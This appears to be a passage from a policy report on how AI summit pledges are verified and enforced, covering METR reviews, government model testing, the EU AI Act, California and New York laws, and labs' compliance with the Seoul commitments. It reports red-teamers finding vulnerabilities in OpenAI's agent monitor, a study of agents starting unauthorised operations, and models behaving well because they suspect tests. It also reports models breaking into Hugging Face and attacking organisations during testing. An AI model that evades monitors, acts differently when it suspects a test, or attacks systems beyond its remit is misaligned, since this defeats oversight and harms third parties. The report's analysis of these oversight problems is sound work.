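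Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission compliance reviews. How much the public would learn from such a review depends on its design. In the most modest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm looks at material such as public documents and organisation charts, and the lab then announces that a review has taken place. In the fullest version, accountants and technical experts also read internal reports, interview staff and examine codebases and monitoring systems. The lab publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Either version would satisfy a summit text that called only for "third-party review".

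METR lists no full compliance review among its publications of 2025 and 2026, though another firm may have done one, perhaps without publishing it. METR has mostly reviewed risk reports, in which a lab argues that some danger from its models is low. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts of the first report METR reviewed, so the reviewers could see what the public version left out. The reviewers also warned that their methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

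These reviews can still go against the company that invited them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey about use of the model, and the reviewers thought the survey's sample size and question framing meant it provided little evidence about the overall risk. They found this by reading the argument carefully, which a lab's own staff may be reluctant to do in public.

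In autumn 2026, METR assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anyone checking an agreement to slow AI development would need a measurement like this.

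Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and the assessment reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The published benchmark analysis gives a growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one, but other reasonable methods give 1.1 to 2.9 times, so a sceptic could argue from those figures alone that little had changed. METR's staff could test Anthropic's claims against its data, but everyone else has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

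Anthropic also dropped part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. In that part, METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports on the company's use of computing power, but METR's assessment does not verify that allocation. Anthropic may have had a good reason to stop, but it didn't need one because METR had access only by invitation.

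METR takes no payment from labs (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), but it depends on them for future access, and it acknowledged that it could lose that access by criticising redactions. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This could make it harder for the company to exclude a single critic, provided that the contracts run for a fixed term.

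### Outside testing of the model

Someone has to run a model to find out what it does, because documents record only what the lab's staff wrote about it. How much this shows about compliance depends on the rule. If a rule requires labs to hold back any model that gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, testers can establish a breach by showing that a released model gives such help. But running a model reveals almost nothing about whether a lab has followed a rule to protect the model's weights from thieves.

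Most government testing depends on voluntary agreements. The American testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with five labs, and Britain's AI Security Institute also examines models before release. In late June, Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did.

In executive order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked officials to design a more regular, voluntary system. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a planned model counts as a "covered frontier model" and, if it does, give the government early access to it. Trump had declined to sign a very similar draft less than two weeks earlier. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, the only substantive difference was that the signed order cut the government's time with a model from 90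 days to 30.

The government cannot count on getting the full 30 days. The order provides for access "for up to 30 days", so a lab that hands over a model for three days complies. The period also ends when the lab releases the model to its other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the government must protect the developer's confidential information and observe nondisclosure terms. If testers find something alarming, they can tell the lab, but the order gives them no power to delay the release. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* quotes the clause against compulsory licences, which also rules out any compulsory "preclearance".

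The tests are also narrow in subject. Before officials defined which models the order covers, TechTarget expected the definition to focus on models that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own. It also questioned how voluntary the scheme would be for companies that want government contracts. The desire for contracts could be the order's strongest source of pressure, since a lab that sells to federal agencies may find it unwise to refuse them access to its models.

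The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the text, the metrics or the date on which companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unreleased on 10 September. Hassabis's argument for keeping tests secret doesn't justify hiding what a participating lab has agreed to do. While those terms are secret, no outsider can tell whether the lab is complying.

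Private evaluators have sometimes had more access than the executive order offers. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to the raw reasoning the models write as they work, for a study of whether AI agents could start operating inside a company without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind but could not make them hard to shut down. The report did not need the companies' approval, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

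But each company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies appear in the report, and a reader can't know whether a fifth took part and left. METR also admits that it sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices are understandable in a pilot, but they would be a serious defect in verifying a rule, where rivals often most want to know how companies compare.

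Outsiders can also test a lab's safeguards. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, so the public has only OpenAI's word for the fixes.

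### When a model suspects a test

Model testing also has a technical limit that better access doesn't remove, which is that a model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's testing, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

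For example, suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves one time in ten when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 of 100 trials, only the other four can reveal misbehaviour, and the chance that the tester sees none is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the model never suspected a test, the chance of 100 clean trials would be roughly 1 in 38,000. A clean record would therefore be strong evidence of good behaviour if the model never suspected a test, but very weak evidence if it suspected one in 96 trials.

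That is a worst case, because a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. Even if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test would still predict its conduct correctly if it suspected tests just as often in ordinary use. The problem arises when a model suspects a test more often during tests than in real work, and the 96% figure alone does not show that difference.

A lab can therefore comply honestly with a summit rule and still release a dangerous model. If it runs every required test and the model passes, the results never reach the threshold that would have triggered more safeguards. Tests could mislead an inspector with full legal powers in the same way. Records of how a model behaved in real use are a useful check because nobody staged those situations, but the verifier would again have to rely on the lab's internal files.

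### Inspection by right

None of these arrangements gives an outsider the right to enter a lab. The closest thing in AI is the EU's AI Act, which did not come from a summit. It lets the European Commission demand documents from a company that supplies a general-purpose model in Europe. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether the company complied, the Commission may evaluate the model itself, and its access can include the source code. Under the Act's original timetable, these powers were due to apply from August 2026. They cover only models on the European market and don't include a general power to inspect labs in person.

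The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for stronger verification. States that join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency's inspectors check those declarations. The inspectors measure stocks, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. If a state obstructs them, the agency's board can report that state to the UN Security Council.

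This system has failed badly at times. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The agency responded with an additional protocol that gives it wider access, but only in states that accept it. North Korea refused an inspection of two suspect sites in 1993, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty soon afterwards. Inspectors could not stop it from building a bomb, but its 1993 refusal was a public breach, so other governments learned that something was probably wrong. By contrast, a lab that declines a voluntary review or withdraws partway through breaks no rule, and outsiders may never find out.

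Nuclear material is also easier to inspect than an AI model. Plutonium is scarce and inspectors can weigh it, whereas someone can copy a model's weights onto another computer and leave the original intact. The nearest equivalent in AI is the large cluster of chips that trains a model, which is expensive, uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. An inspector could probably verify a limit on the computing power used in a training run, but would have nothing definite to measure under a rule that requires "appropriate" safeguards, even with full access to the company.

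### Security and trade secrets

Labs have good security reasons to limit access. Each additional person with access to a model or its security plans adds another way for them to leak, and a thief who obtained the weights would have the model without its developer's safeguards. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In 2026, attackers stole a key for public models from METR, though METR believes they saw nothing sensitive.

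Testing can also go wrong. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its hacking tests. It paused its riskiest tests and resumed most evaluation work around the end of September, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

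Incidents like these are a reason to use careful testers. Homewood and colleagues suggest document rooms, logs of what each reviewer reads and role-based access, which other sensitive industries already use. METR (2026) restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models only by codename. Labs already accept some of this risk when it suits them. Anthropic holds an outside certification of its information security, and OpenAI has committed to third-party audits of its security controls. Cost is a better objection for small firms, because part of the cost of a review is the same whatever the company's size, but it is a weak objection for the labs that summits are mainly about.

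The trade secrets argument for withholding evidence deserves more sympathy than it usually gets. Anthropic said its redactions of METR's assessment were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If the worry is that AI is advancing too fast, publishing one lab's most effective methods could make the problem worse. But this is a reason not to publish the evidence, and Anthropic had already let METR see it. A lab can have good grounds for restricting publication without having any for refusing access to outside assessors.

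The weak point is that Anthropic alone decided what to redact. Readers can't tell whether it removed a passage because it would help competitors or because it would embarrass the company. A second evaluator, or a government body with the same access, could read the full version and state whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion. The company would only have to share its secrets with one more set of trusted readers. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Without that right, the public would have read an estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and would not have known how much of the best evidence was missing.

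## Enforcement: what a breach costs and who can impose it

Enforcement means making a lab worse off because it broke a rule. Proof of a breach does the lab no harm unless someone acts on it. If customers leave for a cheaper rival in the same month that a lab breaks a pledge, the lab loses money, but nobody has enforced the pledge, because the customers left over price.

### When a penalty deters

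The usual way to judge whether a penalty is large enough comes from the economics of crime, a field that Gary Becker opened up in 1968. A company that cares only about money keeps a rule if breaking it would cost more, on average, than it brings in:

gain from breach < chance of detection × penalty

"Detection" is shorthand for several steps. Someone has to notice the breach, prove it and be willing to impose the penalty.

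Suppose a rule makes labs wait 30 days before using a new model to develop others, and a lab would gain $100 million by starting at once. (All figures here are invented.) Outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing, and if they do, a regulator has a 20% chance of proving the breach and penalising it. The overall chance of a penalty is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, so only a penalty above $1 billion deters the lab. If inspectors with access to the lab's records raised the overall chance to 50%, a penalty above $200 million would be enough. Better verification can therefore make up for a smaller penalty, but even when detection is certain, the penalty still has to exceed the gain.

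Few companies care only about money. A lab may keep a rule even when breaking it would be profitable, because its staff would object or its customers would stop trusting it. The condition is most useful where the gain from a breach is large, as it may be when labs are racing each other. Demanding rules usually need larger penalties because there is more to gain by breaking them, as Downs and colleagues showed for tariffs.

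No AI summit can fine a lab, so the penalty has to come from a government that has written the summit's demands into its own law, an agency that treats a broken promise as deception, or other states and the markets that follow them.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union. The company must document the model, inform firms that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train.

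According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), companies that sign the EU AI Act's Code of Practice must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in the summer of 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses to sign, like Meta, must still meet the Act's duties in another way (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

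The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now examine documents and models and order a company to correct a fault (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September a Commission spokesman said it could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

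If the Act contained the 30-day rule from the example, and the lab had yearly sales of $20 billion, the largest possible fine would be $600 million. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine would be $60 million, less than the $100 million the lab would gain from the breach. The chance of detection would have to exceed one in six to deter the lab. The lab could lose more if the Commission ordered the model off the European market. If Europe supplied a fifth of the lab's sales, each month of absence would cost it about $330 million in revenue, so two months would cost more than the maximum fine. But European businesses would also lose the model, so a lab might doubt that the Commission would order the withdrawal.

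The chance of detection is harder to estimate. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 staff. METR needed two and a half full-time staff for its 11-week assessment of Anthropic. At that rate, even a unit this small could run about 14 such assessments at once if it did nothing else. But Anthropic had invited METR in. A lab with something to hide would presumably cooperate less, so the Commission would need more people to learn as much.

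The Commission has already had one test case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. An open letter that Uuk summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) describes the general problem that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves.

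The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and it later asked how many there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. On the record, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

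The Commission might lose such a case because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts doubted in October that the Act extends that far. If they are right, the EU can impose large fines over products that labs sell, but those fines may not cover some of the most dangerous things that happen before a sale.

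Punishing these two companies could also discourage disclosure. If a lab expects to be fined for an incident it reports, and thinks nobody would otherwise find out, it does better by keeping quiet. To prevent this, the expected penalty for concealment has to be larger than the penalty for the incident. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, which helps because a lab that conceals an incident then has to trust every employee who knows about it not to report it.

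### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

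That is a small fraction of the $100 million gain in the example. Even if detection were certain, the attorney general would have to prove more than 100 separate violations to deter the lab.

SB 53's duty to follow one's own framework also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to make the next version vaguer, though the company would have to publish a justification for any material change. If a lab promises outside testers 30 days with a model and gives them 10, it has clearly broken its promise, but if it promises only "appropriate" testing, the attorney general has little to prove. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing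 development. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

The low penalty has a reasonable defence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which companies design and disclose their own risk management and the state checks their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favours compulsory transparency as a starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Publishing a report costs little, so a lab gains little by refusing, and a $1 million penalty may be enough to make it publish, though not to make it hold back a valuable model.

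But the law produced less evidence in its first year than it might have. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply to the Hugging Face breach. The likely reason is its definition of a critical safety incident, which includes loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that legislators made to an earlier, broader version to answer the bill's opponents. They limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

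New York followed a similar course. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Technology companies had lobbied her heavily, and the *New York Law Journal* (2025) judged that the result went no further in substance than California's law. The amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York may end up with the stronger law because a standing regulator can make vague duties precise without waiting for a lawsuit.

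| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can act | European Commission | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
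| Use by early December 2026 | Requests for information; formal cases reportedly in preparation | No known case | Not yet in effect |

The federal government may challenge both state laws. Eight days before Hochul signed RAISE, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that RAISE could be a target.

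### Did the summits cause these laws?

If the summits led to the EU code and SB 53, they deserve credit for the only fines that labs now face for neglecting catastrophic risks. The most likely cause is the Seoul pledge of May 2024, in which companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve had published them by the time Stelling and colleagues assessed them, and both the EU code and SB 53 now require such frameworks.

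The AI Act was under way long before the summits, and EU governments gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. The European Parliament had voted for duties on the models behind chatbots in June 2023, five months before Bletchley. The code came in 2025 and could have drawn on frameworks that labs wrote because of Seoul. But the Act already required labs to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the experts who drafted the code would have needed something like those frameworks anyway.

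California's case is less clear. SB 53 never mentions Seoul or any other summit. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the pledge. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and convened a group of experts. The committee's analysis of SB 53 and Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, both describe SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the experts' recommendations.

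Two details suggest otherwise. The law's opening findings state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but that their reporting was uneven, so the state should make reporting compulsory. The committee also relied on the first *International AI Safety Report*, which exists because of the Bletchley summit, for its list of risks and its explanation of why legislators struggle to time their laws.

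These details show that legislators used what the summits had helped produce, but not that they would have done nothing without it. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul commitments, so the model for SB 53's main duty was available regardless. California would probably have passed some law on frontier AI without the summits, though perhaps with a weaker case for it or a different main duty.

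New York's law draws more on California's SB 53 than on the Seoul summit. Ziosi says SB 53 inspired it, which is true of the final version. But New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and the governor later brought it into line with California's.

### When a broken promise is a deception

A voluntary pledge can also become enforceable without any new AI law, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Broadly, it has to show that a company said or left out something likely to mislead reasonable consumers about a matter that would affect their choices.

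The standard example is Facebook, which the FTC charged in 2011 with breaking its promises about users' privacy. Facebook settled without a fine and accepted an order on its future conduct. The FTC later accused it of violating that order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so the large penalty comes only with a second breach.

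The FTC's 2026 investigation of AI companies may test whether the same reasoning covers promises about safety. One difficulty is that a lab could argue that its promise to test for biological weapons did not influence anyone's decision to subscribe, because such testing mainly protects people who never use the product, whereas a privacy promise is about the customer's own data. Another is that the promise has to be definite enough to break, and much of the language that Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks would be difficult to prove false.

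California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, whether or not any customer relied on them, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. If a lab signs a summit pledge to have outsiders test for such risks and later falsely announces that it has done so, California could sue over the announcement even though the pledge was voluntary. This is probably the most direct way a summit pledge can lead to a penalty today. But the state can recover at most $1 million per violation, and it has no false statement to sue over if the lab says nothing about its pledge.

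### Penalties between states: the Financial Action Task Force

The G7 has some experience of turning a summit statement into pressure on governments. At their 1989 summit in Paris, G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force to combat money laundering, and it now also covers the financing of terrorism. In his article for Brookings, Wheeler proposes the task force as one of the models for AI.

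The Task Force is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. It publishes recommendations, such as requiring banks to establish who their customers are. Experts from other countries review a state's laws and how well they work. If the state does badly, the Task Force can put it on a public "grey list" and monitor its progress on an agreed plan. It also keeps a shorter "black list", which has long included Iran and North Korea, and calls on other governments to protect their financial systems against the countries on it.

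Banks and investors impose much of the cost by checking payments to a listed country more closely or by refusing to deal with it. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. They tried to control for the other problems that tend to put investors off listed countries, but the estimate probably shouldn't be taken as exact. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker than others to make terrorist financing a crime in line with the Task Force's standards, which she attributed partly to market pressure. Her finding is good evidence that listing affects legislation but weaker evidence that it affects crime, since a government can pass a law and not enforce it.

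So a summit body with no legal power can impose a real penalty, which is evidence against the view that soft law is always ineffective. But the Task Force did not publish its first blacklist until 2000, 11 years after the Paris summit. It also has less power over its strongest members. Its 2016 review found that the United States did not comply with the standard on identifying the real owners of companies, but the Task Force did not grey-list the country.

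This is a serious weakness for AI, because a list of governments that fail to supervise their labs would have to include the United States or China to matter. Someone would also have to impose the penalty, as banks do. A small country fears losing access to dollars, but giving up American models would hurt many governments more than losing their business would hurt the United States.

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to support it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities but cannot penalise banks itself. If the new board follows that model, its members' own regulators would have to penalise companies.

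### Basel III

Bank regulation already works this way. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee replaced much of Basel II with stricter standards, known as Basel III, which G20 leaders endorsed in Seoul in 2010. Basel III raised the minimum that a bank must hold in common equity, the most reliable form of capital, from 2% to 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, and added a buffer of 2.5%. A bank that dips into the buffer has to limit its dividends and bonuses. This penalty is well designed because it starts automatically, grows with the shortfall, and falls on the shareholders and managers who could have prevented it.

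The committee imposes none of this. Its standards have no legal force until countries put them into their own law, which national supervisors then enforce. The committee reviews how closely each member's rules follow the standards. In 2014 it judged the EU's version "materially non-compliant", but the EU suffered no formal penalty. European banks had to follow European law, including the parts that were weaker than the standard.

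Central bank governors from the Group of Ten, a slightly larger set of rich countries than the G7, founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed. Wheeler states incorrectly that G7 leaders created it after the 2008 crisis. By the time leaders demanded tougher rules in 2008, the committee had been writing standards for decades, and national supervisors could already inspect banks, restrict them and often close them. An AI summit that founds a standards body today has no such supervisors to rely on in the United States, where labs' work with federal testers remains voluntary. The EU, whose powers are four months old, comes closest to being able to enforce an international standard on labs.

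### The order that stopped two models

The most abrupt constraint on a lab in 2026 came from outside these arrangements. In June the Trump administration barred non-Americans, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unspecified national security concern. Anthropic suspended the models for all its customers to comply, according to the Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

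Judged by its effect, the order did more than any declaration, because Anthropic was selling the models and would almost certainly have continued without it. The order also shows that a government can stop a leading lab's product within days, which contradicts the common claim that these companies are too powerful to control. Less than two weeks earlier, the same administration had published an executive order that ruled out compulsory licensing.

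The order was not enforcement, however, because nobody had said which rule Anthropic broke. A rule sets out in advance what companies must do and applies equally to like cases. This order applied to two named models from one company for an undisclosed reason. OpenAI or Google could not learn from it what to avoid, and as far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic could not have avoided it by behaving differently. The deterrence condition doesn't apply, since it requires a breach whose expected penalty a lab can weigh beforehand.

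Unpredictable power may also deter labs. A lab that fears another such order may consult officials before each release and hold back anything that might alarm them. But this teaches the lab to please the administration, which need not make its models safer. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a national security memorandum that shows how much these two aims can differ. It directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, as Tanner and colleagues at Brookings note. Unlike the order against Anthropic, the memorandum is a general rule with a penalty that companies can foresee, but it penalises labs for exercising restraint.

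Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the June order showed the need to "build out and diversify", and Zach Meyers, a researcher in Brussels, warned that countries cut off from advanced models would be extremely vulnerable. If other governments respond by building their own models or buying them elsewhere, a future US order to stop a model will affect fewer of the world's users. The US government could turn its power to stop models into a rule by publishing the concern that led to the June order and applying the same standard to every lab.

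## Compliance and durability: what companies did with pledges they had signed

Nobody can fine a lab simply for ignoring a summit pledge, so the best evidence of how much the pledges constrained companies is what they did after signing. That evidence bears on three separate questions, which people often conflate: whether a company did what it signed, whether what it did was adequate, and whether it kept the promise once doing so put it at a disadvantage. A lab could publish a safety framework on time, fill it with promises too vague to break, and delete the most demanding one a year later. It would have complied with the pledge, but its framework would have been inadequate and one of its promises wouldn't have lasted.

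### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, is far more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. Each company agreed to assess the risks of its most advanced models, set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to give this work enough staff and money, report publicly on it, and explain what part outsiders played. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

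The pledge has a deadline and names the companies that have to act. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and nobody judges whether it has kept the pledge. A company's approach to the commitments "may evolve in the future", as long as it explains the change publicly.

At the earlier Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet done so.

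The record on the Seoul deadline is better:

| When the company published a framework | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (17 May 2024) |
| Between the summit and January 2025 | Naver, Magic |
| 3 to 11 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft), Cohere |
| 17 February 2025, after the deadline | Nvidia |
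| Related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, as having failed to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the six that published nothing and describes the partial efforts of IBM and Samsung. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compiles every public version of these frameworks and still finds only twelve companies with one in September 2026. Nvidia published its framework a week late, and no signatory seems to have caught up since.

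The dates are good evidence that the pledge changed what some companies did. Six of the twelve frameworks appeared in the nine days up to the end of the Paris summit, which is hard to explain without the deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI, though, had already done what this part of the pledge committed them to do. Google DeepMind published four days before Seoul, perhaps because it knew the pledge was coming. The EU's code began to require frameworks later in 2025 and California's SB 53 in January 2026, so Microsoft and Amazon would probably have had to write one soon anyway. The pledge may have led them to do so some months earlier.

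The companies that published nothing could argue that they make no models covered by the commitments, which apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This is plausible for Inflection, which lost most of its staff to Microsoft before the summit. It is less plausible for Mistral and Zhipu, which still compete to build large general-purpose models. Mistral has also signed the EU code, which requires it to give the AI Office a framework. It may therefore have written one, but the Seoul commitments require companies to publish theirs.

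Missing the deadline had no visible consequence. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was last updated on 7 February 2025, when officials added the latecomers to the list. They appear to have removed no companies.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A company can publish its framework and still face complaints that it ignored the rest of the pledge. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. It published a short model card about three weeks later and added detail after that.

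The missing information mattered because, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Google reported in its model card that Gemini had passed its "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks. Google sets that threshold below the level it considers dangerous, so passing it was a reason for closer attention but did not by itself require Google to hold the model back.

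In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The wording of the pledge favours Google, because the companies promised to report on their models and didn't specify when. However, a safety report is most useful before people start using the model, and calling a public release "experimental" doesn't reduce the risk. Google probably did what the pledge literally required, but the pledge was badly drafted.

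### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework is also little evidence that the framework is good. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral, which has published no framework, last, but it also gave a failing grade to xAI, which has published several versions of one.

Stelling and colleagues, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, examined the documents in more detail. They scored each of the 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria and supported the 780 scores with quotations from the frameworks. Totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the 12 on every criterion.

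| Dimension | What a good framework would do | Median | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification | List known dangers and look for unknown ones | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | State how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Specify safeguards and check that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Say who decides and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |

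The overall peer ceiling was 54%, three times the median of 18%, so a typical company could have improved a great deal by copying its rivals.

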